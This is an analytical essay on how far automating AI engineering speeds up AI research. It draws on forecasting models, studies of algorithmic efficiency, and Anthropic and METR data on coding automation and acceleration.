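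Whether a company can make up for scarce compute with easily written code therefore depends largely on how often results from small experiments hold in large models. The maths team, for example, could test a hundred versions of its filter on a small model in a week and still not know which would help the large one.

The interviewers spoke to five researchers they already knew, who were guessing about a situation nobody has seen. The imagined company had automated everything, including the choice of experiments. A company that automates only engineering should expect less progress than these researchers did, since most of its extra labour would go into carrying out ideas rather than finding better ones.

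Research compute isn't completely fixed, however. At the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, a company could double its research compute by diverting a third of its training compute. That would delay or shrink its next model, but it might be worth doing if engineers had become so productive that good experiments were waiting for compute.

### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed account of how coding, compute and taste combine is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how AI will speed up its own development. A comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the same post for discussion, gives the equations.

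The model first divides coding labour into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as it becomes more capable. Extra work on one task can only slightly make up for too little work on another, so a few tasks that AI can't do will slow coding as a whole. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because coders working in parallel get in one another's way.

Coding labour and experiment compute together produce experiment throughput, the number of useful-sized experiments the company can run. The model combines them with the same formula as before, setting r at −0.155, which is within the range Forethought favours. Compute has diminishing returns in the model, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

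Next, the model multiplies throughput by research taste, which measures how much the company gains from each experiment:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Research effort raises software efficiency, S, which Cunningham and colleagues call algorithmic efficiency. Improvements become harder to find as S grows:

growth of S per year = S^(1−β) × research effort

If β is 1, for example, a company whose software is twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving it by the same percentage each year. Finally, better software makes the next AI model more capable, which then codes better and has better research taste, so the process repeats.

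The Automated Coder milestone is reached when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that coding at that milestone would be about 20 times as productive as it would be without AI, or 32 times in its full model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI now makes coding twice as productive.

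These figures are for coding, and research speeds up by much less. If 32 means 32 times as much coding labour in parallel, taking the square root reduces it to 5.7. With equal weights on labour and compute, experiment throughput then rises by a factor of about 2.2. If 32 already allows for coders getting in one another's way, throughput rises by a factor of about 4.5. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a large improvement in coding can produce a moderate improvement in research in this model.

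The speedup in research from unlimited coding labour is one of the model's least certain numbers. The comment that sets out the equations gives the developers' 90% interval as 2 to 201 times. At the low end, an AI that did all of a company's coding perfectly would only double the pace of research, while at the high end it could speed research up about 200-fold even if people still chose every experiment.

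### Why taste multiplies scarce compute

Suppose two teams each have enough compute for 40 experiments a month, and both use all of it. On the first team, one experiment in 20 leads to a lasting improvement, so it makes two improvements a month. On the second, one in five does, so it makes eight. An AI that writes code instantly won't help the first team catch up, because it already uses all its compute. It needs either four times the compute or ideas that work four times as often.

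Scarce compute therefore makes extra coding labour less valuable, but not better research taste. In the calculation above, doubling coding labour again, from 32 to 64 times, raises throughput by only about 16%, whereas doubling taste doubles research effort however much compute the company has. The AI Futures Project writes that further coding automation matters "less and less" once experiment compute runs short.

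The example leaves out that easier coding can improve the slower team's results even if its taste stays the same. The team can test each idea on a tiny model, then choose which to run on the cluster from those that pass. This only works for ideas whose value shows up at small scale, so how much it helps depends on the question that Forethought's five researchers disagree about.

Researchers differ a good deal in taste. In the December 2025 model, the best researcher in a thousand is assumed to get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. In an earlier survey that Forethought describes, eight AI researchers compared a company where everyone was as good as the median employee with one where everyone was as good as the best. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times as fast. Both numbers are mainly impressions, since nobody has tested researchers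 this way.

If they are roughly right, a company could improve its research taste without automating it. Today it needs many researchers partly because experiments take so much work to carry out. Once AI does that work, the company could let its best researchers choose nearly all the experiments. Under the model's assumption about how taste varies between people, letting the top tenth of researchers choose every experiment would nearly double average taste. The actual gain would be smaller, since the best researchers already set the direction for many others and have limited time. Still, automating engineering can change which people set the research direction.

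### Forecasts for the Automated Coder and what follows

In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than either expected. The August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, giving his first forecast, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, with no pause.

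These dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of the length of coding task that AI can complete is assumed to come more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption in the earlier AI Futures Model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model avoids this problem but doesn't separate research taste from engineering, so it can't show how much progress automating engineering alone would bring.

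In August the AI Futures Project responded to this weakness by adding two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the coding method before he chose his inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

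The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. In a December post, Kokotajlo forecast the Automated Coder for 2030 and the Superhuman AI Researcher for 2031. With Lifland's settings, the model's median run took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined in the model as AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The forecasters' own medians were shorter, at about two years for Lifland and one and a half for Kokotajlo, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year.

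The length of this gap depends heavily on how fast AI's taste improves. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, better taste, without more compute or better coding, was enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. Better coding doesn't make successive doublings faster in the model, because compute soon limits what it can add.

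The August update accounted for the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress less likely. After seeing early results from a test of AI taste, Lifland also raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far the best researchers exceed the median, which had the opposite effect.

In the model, a system that can do all the engineering but has no taste may not exist for long. With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI already had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time it made coding about ten times faster, on the stricter measure that allows for coders getting in one another's way. He thought this sounded about right, but the result depends on guesses about how coding and taste improve together. One commenter suggested that the two may not be separate skills, and that taste might be coding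 ability applied to large enough tasks.

### How researchers acquire taste

The AI Futures Model treats taste as a general ability that improves as AI becomes more capable. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the same post, thinks this overlooks where taste comes from. He sees taste as a collection of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, and thinks those rules have to come from experiments, whether researchers run them themselves or learn from colleagues and textbooks.

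These rules also become outdated. A researcher who has spent two years training small models may know which gains are real at that size, but when her company moves to much larger models or new kinds of data, some of what she knows stops being true. Sourbut compares taste to a stock that experiments add to and that loses value as the frontier moves. Reading every paper would add a lot to the stock once, but wouldn't keep it up to date. Thinking longer about each experiment would help somewhat, though he expects the benefit to shrink quickly.

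If Sourbut is right, compute matters in two ways, because experiments produce results now and help researchers choose better experiments later. Automating engineering could then also improve research taste. A researcher who can run five experiments in the time one used to take gets feedback five times as often, and should learn faster which of her ideas work.

The gain may be smaller than this suggests, because faster research makes a researcher's taste become outdated faster. Suppose she learns the same amount from every experiment and loses a fixed share of her knowledge each time the field advances by a given amount. If she runs three times as many experiments and the field moves three times as fast, she gains and loses knowledge three times as quickly, and her taste settles at the same level as before. It improves only if the number of experiments grows by a larger factor than the pace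 of progress. That is likely when most of the extra experiments are small, but small experiments may teach her less about the large models her company cares about.

She also has to see the results. The earlier worry that people who stop writing code will notice less about their experiments applies here too. If an AI system runs 500 experiments and gives her a one-page summary, she may learn less than she once did from running ten herself.

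The system itself would have seen all 500. Current AI models don't automatically learn from their work the way people do, but a company could keep the records and train its next model on them. A system that people used only for engineering would then produce experience that its successor could use to learn research taste. How quickly the successor developed taste would depend on how much it learned from each experiment, which Sourbut considers as important as the number of experiments.

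## Whether past AI progress came from new ideas or from incremental engineering

If most past progress in AI needed little research taste, a system that only does engineering could take the field a long way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* that most of that progress came from unglamorous engineering.

### Clark's argument

Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but may not need to in order to automate its own development. Every so often, people have an idea that makes AI far more efficient. His examples are the transformer (the network design that all current frontier language models use) and mixture-of-experts (in which a model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text). The rest of the time, researchers take a system that works, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale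 it up again. Many other experiments repeat earlier ones with different settings. Intuition helps people choose which settings to vary, but a program can choose them too, and researchers have long used programs to search for better network designs.

Clark quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He concludes that fairly uncreative AI systems could push AI forward, "albeit at a slower rate" than systems with new insights. He puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 at over 60%, though he is partly counting on future models becoming more creative.

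Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but finds it unclear how much of AI research it can automate, because research may need different skills. He also mentions Move 37, a move experts hadn't expected, which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ten years later, Clark could not point to a more impressive flash of insight from an AI system, and he counts this as weak evidence against AI creativity.

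Anthropic makes the same argument in its June essay, in reply to the objection that choosing problems matters most. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from the cycle of scaling, breaking and fixing that Claude is now good at. It also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how soon it gets results. The essay uses the same two examples and Edison line as Clark, so it adds little independent support for Clark's argument.

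Both essays argue persuasively that big ideas are rare. But rare ideas can still account for most of the progress, so the argument also depends on how much each one contributed.

### Measuring an idea in compute

Studies of algorithmic efficiency measure an improvement by how much training compute it saves, so a method that achieves the same result with a third of the compute counts as a threefold improvement.

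In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues statistically analyzed more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scaling and the rest to algorithms. They estimated that the transformer alone improved performance as much as a 3- to 46-fold increase in compute would have. These results fit Clark's picture of a field that advances mainly through scaling, but the ranges are wide, and the method can't show much about individual changes.

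For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for an older version to see how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made little difference. A newer way of adjusting the learning rate during training saved less than 5% of the compute, and a newer activation function, a simple operation inside the network, made training 17% more efficient. But moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a reasonable range, made it 87% more efficient.

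Multiplying four of these gains predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but when the researchers put all four old components back at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't fit together. Measuring each improvement separately therefore exaggerates the combined improvement.

They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before. At the smallest scale, the modern transformer was about 8 times as efficient, and its advantage grew with compute. For both designs, the prediction error (the "loss") falls towards a floor as compute C rises:

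loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here A is a constant for each design, and α is about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. If a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to match the gain. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues call this kind of improvement scale-dependent. The smaller changes to the transformer showed little sign of scale dependence.

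The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger, while the 2022 rule makes both about ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the newer rule from published formulas.

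### Splitting the gains up to 2023

The gains multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add. A doubling of efficiency counts as 1 and a fourfold gain as 2. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimates for the compute of a leading training run in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
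| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 8.46 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.89 | 16% |
| Smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 1.38 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,400 times | 11.73 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the measured gain, which weakens the argument that progress came mostly from incremental engineering. The compute of frontier models has grown about 4.2 times a year, so a 352-fold increase takes about four years. Clark's "slower rate" could therefore be much slower, since a field that had only refined LSTMs would have been about four years behind by 2023, assuming it could have trained LSTMs that large at all.

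However, the transformer provided only about a sixfold gain at the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. Nearly six of its 8.5 doublings appeared only because companies later trained models with roughly ten million times as much compute. The idea and the scaling would each have achieved much less without the other, so there is no correct way to divide those six doublings between them.

The shares also depend on how much compute the calculation assumes. If the largest runs had used 10,000 times less compute, the original transformer's advantage would have been about 65-fold on the fitted curves, while the smaller changes would still have given about a 2.6-fold gain. Excluding the balance of model size and data, the smaller changes' share would rise from 14% to about 19%. At the smallest scale tested, where the transformer's advantage was only sixfold, their share would be about 35%.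 Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the study to show that the total gain also depends on compute. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the compute companies actually used, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations.

The starting date also affects the result. If the count begins once transformers are in use, the remaining gain is only 9.6-fold, and the smaller changes make up 42% of it. Clark's description of progress between breakthroughs fits this later period better, but the period also includes far less progress.

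The estimate for the transformer is shaky. In February 2026, Ho criticised it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the researchers extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. In their own sensitivity test, the researchers varied the gap between the two values of α by 25% in each direction, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, the version for the ICML 2026 conference had a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

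The shares vary less than the total. If the other two factors stay the same, the smaller changes contribute between 9% and 15% across that whole range. Mixture-of-experts could make their share smaller still. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites later studies that put the gain at 7 and 20 times and found that it grew with compute. Clark counts mixture-of-experts among the rare ideas, and doing the same here would leave less for routine improvements.

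### Better data and larger training runs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested improvements in training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, data accounts for about 65% of the total gain and model recipes for 35%.

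That split is only approximate because the gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, but based on the yearly rate Patel and Han report, the 2025 recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as those from 2019.

The work on data looks much more like incremental engineering than the transformer does. People scraped more of the web, extracted the text more cleanly and trained programs to pick out the pages that most improved a model. Patel and Han cite an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. A system that automates engineering could do most of that work once someone had decided what to look for.

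Careful data selection may not help the largest models as much as it helps small ones. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of text matters more, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became harmful with enough compute. Ho still thinks most recent software progress may come from data, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. He isn't convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the measured gains, which he estimates at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

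In all of these figures, the fixes in Clark's cycle account for little of the progress. As models get larger, training can become unstable or very slow, or run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by removing obstacles like these, which would otherwise have kept companies from using more compute. A study that compares two methods at the same small scale can't detect this benefit, because the older method still works at that scale. The 12% share for smaller changes therefore probably understates the contribution of incremental engineering.

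So Clark describes the routine work well, but that work depended on a growing supply of compute, which engineers can't produce by writing better code. If AI makes the fixes ten times faster and compute still grows 4.2-fold a year, the engineers will spend much of their time waiting for a bigger cluster. This limit concerns the size of the final training run and is separate from the shortage of compute for experiments. Ho writes that existing models of an intelligence explosion omit it, and he now considers an explosion less likely, though still possible. The limit may not apply to improvements in data, since companies can make them without a larger training run.

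### How people find the big ideas

The move from the 2020 scaling rule to the 2022 one contributed more than all the smaller changes together. Researchers found the new rule by training models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting curves to the results, which required no sudden insight. Others later traced the error in the 2020 rule to the use of very small models, some uncounted parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training. A system good at running experiments could plausibly have found all of this if somebody had asked it to check the rule.

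Forethought points out that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise, because it enlarges their advantage. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would need less research taste to see that it worked. More compute could therefore partly replace taste, whereas the AI Futures Model treats the two as separate factors.

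But somebody still has to think of the design and build it before anyone can see that it works, and there are far too many possible designs to test them all at large scale. Small-scale tests don't solve this problem, because some ideas only work on large models, as the researchers Forethought interviewed pointed out. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

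Incremental work also involves more judgement than "perspiration" implies. Between 2020 and 2022, a team could have followed the Kaplan rule carefully, fixed every crash and still wasted much of its compute, because it was scaling the wrong thing. At the scale of a 2023 frontier run, this mistake would mean using 3.7 times as much compute as necessary. Clark's cycle begins with choosing what to scale, and a system that only executes research would leave that choice to people. The 99% in Edison's remark is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of research that such a system could do.

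### Whether the pattern will continue

Language models improved greatly between 2018 and 2023 without a replacement for the transformer. An AI system that could only refine existing designs could have contributed to much of that progress. A pause rule triggered only when AI invents something as important as the transformer might therefore not take effect during several years of very rapid progress.

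The four-year delay in the LSTM example applies to AI working without human ideas, and Clark's argument is about whether AI could make progress that way. If AI does the engineering and people still choose the direction, people can keep inventing things at least as often as before, and perhaps more often, because they can test ideas sooner. With the work divided this way, the history suggests that people would supply most of the rare, valuable changes and AI would do the engineering that makes them useful at scale.

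No one knows how soon the next such change will come, because two in about ten years are too few to estimate a rate. If they arrive at random, the record is statistically compatible with a rate of one every year and a half or one every forty years.

Some researchers expect new ideas to matter more in future. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that AI might need a new architecture to acquire it. It considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving.

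Forethought thinks the history of AI progress could lead people to overestimate or underestimate future progress. If most past gains needed more compute, progress with fixed compute should be slower than older estimates implied. But much larger training runs might make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, and nobody can judge their value from algorithms that worked on smaller models.

The studies also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Forethought suspects that the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with scale but found no conclusive evidence. For most of the period studied, people also did nearly all the engineering themselves, often while working out their own ideas, so the older record can't show what happens when engineering becomes ten times cheaper and the supply of human ideas stays about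 the same. Only evidence from the period since coding agents came into wide use can begin to show that.

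## What automated engineering has so far done to the pace of AI research

Most of the public evidence since coding agents came into wide use concerns one company, Anthropic. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year ago. Both measurements are uncertain, but comparing them gives some idea of how much automated engineering speeds up research when people still choose the direction.

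### How much of the engineering Claude does

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

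Each engineer also merges far more code. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa cites figures showing that it then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

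The two counts are somewhat inconsistent. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code in the second quarter, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024, even though people now write very little code by hand. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work and that the other 20% includes automatically generated code.

Some of the new code also does little for research. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which customers' programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says nobody would have done this work without Claude, and a more reliable service doesn't make the next model more capable. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and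 confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. That fix is more likely to have sped up research, because the jobs couldn't run until someone found the problem.

On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success if a separate Claude model judges that the agent clearly finished the task without needing corrections. The rise is probably more reliable than the 76% figure, since a lenient judge would inflate the success rate in both periods.

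Code review remains a bottleneck at Anthropic, even though an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before staff merge them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. That makes it a useful extra check, but Anthropic can't yet rely on it alone to remove the bottleneck.

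### The training-code test

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the final code has to pass the same correctness checks as before. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

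Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a company that used Mythos Preview wouldn't train its models 52 times faster. If the starting code uses only 1% of the chips' capacity, a programmer could make it up to 100 times faster. But if a company's real training code already uses 40%, the limit is 2.5 times. Companies have good reason to optimise that code, since it runs on their most expensive machines.

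The test is more useful for comparing models, because they all start with the same code. It shows that Claude has become much better at engineering tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Even a modest speedup of real training code would help research. If Claude made every experiment run 20% faster, the company could run 20% more of them on the same chips, which would slightly ease the shortage of experiment compute.

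### What people say about their own productivity

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated the gain at about 12 times on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

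Kwa borrows a rule of thumb for converting researchers' output into the pace of R&D, under which a 12-fold rise in output should make R&D about 3.9 times as fast. METR estimates that R&D is actually about twice as fast, so the poll figures are probably too high, unless much of the gain hasn't reached finished models yet.

METR was already worried about surveys. In a review published in May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic change how it frames its survey questions, ask more people and offer finer-grained answer options. The review also said that the evidence in Anthropic's original February risk report would probably not have convinced METR that the risk from automated R&D was very low, although later evidence did.

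Experiments with software developers outside Anthropic give another reason for caution. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to work with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025. It couldn't say by how much, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may have been the ones AI helped most.

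In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, around the time the experiment found that AI was slowing people down. The two groups did different work, so both results may be right, but recalled gains are less reliable than measured ones.

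Code volume is also a poor measure of useful output outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, about 14 times the 2025 rate. It would be hard to argue that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast.

### The share of research that Claude leads

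Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more than code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the share of work Claude "leads", meaning work at AL4, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that consistently overrated Claude would inflate both the February and August figures, so this bias alone wouldn't easily explain such a large rise, but it could still make the 26% too high.

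If that 26% were a share of people's working time, and Claude eliminated it without helping anywhere else, research would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher, so Claude's partial help with the other 74% of the work, which an index of AI-led tasks misses, probably matters a good deal. But the index isn't necessarily weighted by time, and METR's estimate is for October, when Claude may have been leading more of the work.

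*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the rapid rise in Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If choosing research directions is among the last tasks left, progress on the index could slow sharply before it reaches 100%.

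### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. One of its main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the acceleration since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR put the acceleration at around 2-fold, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

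Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic may therefore have sped up more than the field as a whole, perhaps partly by catching up with competitors.

METR's data also included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's estimate, in the document it published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference between the two estimates to these newer models. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Outsiders who can test only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

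The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the kind AI does best. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.

thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed a different measure of pace in November. It published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks, but it leaves out later training, including reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened.

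### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to automated engineering, such as a new way of training them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared different curves by how well each predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models first appeared in 2024, however, so METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes some of their effect.

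METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the later acceleration at Anthropic. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess, based largely on the redacted evidence, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

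If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research about 1.7 times as fast. In July, Kwa made an estimate that started with the amount of code, and his central figure for researchers' output also implies a 1.7-fold rise in the pace of R&D. The agreement is encouraging, but Kwa works at METR, and his estimate used code from the spring, when Anthropic had weaker models.

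People were still in charge during most of this acceleration, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Anthropic is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when AI does most of the engineering and people set the direction, although Claude also helps with other parts of research.

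Anthropic's assessment changed during 2026. In the document it published with Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI and came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement. In its August risk report, it again concluded that its models had not doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed in part, finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its September document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

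*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the twofold threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The statements can both be true because the first is about a released model and the second takes in the company's future, but a pause rule would have triggered only if it used the second.

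### What the slower pace implies about engineering

Amdahl's law can also give a rough estimate of how much of research is engineering. If AI makes engineering 8 times faster and leaves everything else alone, research will go less than twice as fast only when:

(1 − f) + f/8 > 1/2

Solving this gives an engineering share, f, below 4/7, or about 57%. If AI has made research 1.7 times as fast, f is about 47%. Some researchers thought they spent 50% or 60% of their time on coding, which is close to these figures, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions.

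| Assumption | Largest engineering share that fits less than a twofold gain |
|---|---|
| Engineering is 8 times faster and nothing else changes | 57% |
| Engineering is really only 4 times faster | 67% |
| The gain reflects earlier work, when engineering was 2.5 times faster | 83% |
| AI also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster | 42% |
| Engineering is 8 times faster, but progress also depends on compute | 82% |

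The eightfold figure is the weakest of these assumptions. It measures code merged per engineer per day, but Amdahl's law requires the speed-up per hour of engineering. The law also assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, so eight times as much code should mean eight times as many finished projects. If Anthropic's research has less than doubled in pace, each unit of progress now takes more than four times as much code as before.

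Some of the extra code probably does very little. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Other code may replace thinking, as when the maths team tests all twelve versions of its filter. When that happens, the simple calculation no longer works.

Faster engineering could also produce a large gain that takes months to appear in finished models. Much of the research behind Mythos Preview was probably done in late 2025, when engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as before. The April finding that AI was far from doubling the pace of research therefore can't show what eight times as much code would do. Anthropic's higher estimates later in the year are what we would expect from such a delay, although better models would also have helped with other research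 tasks.

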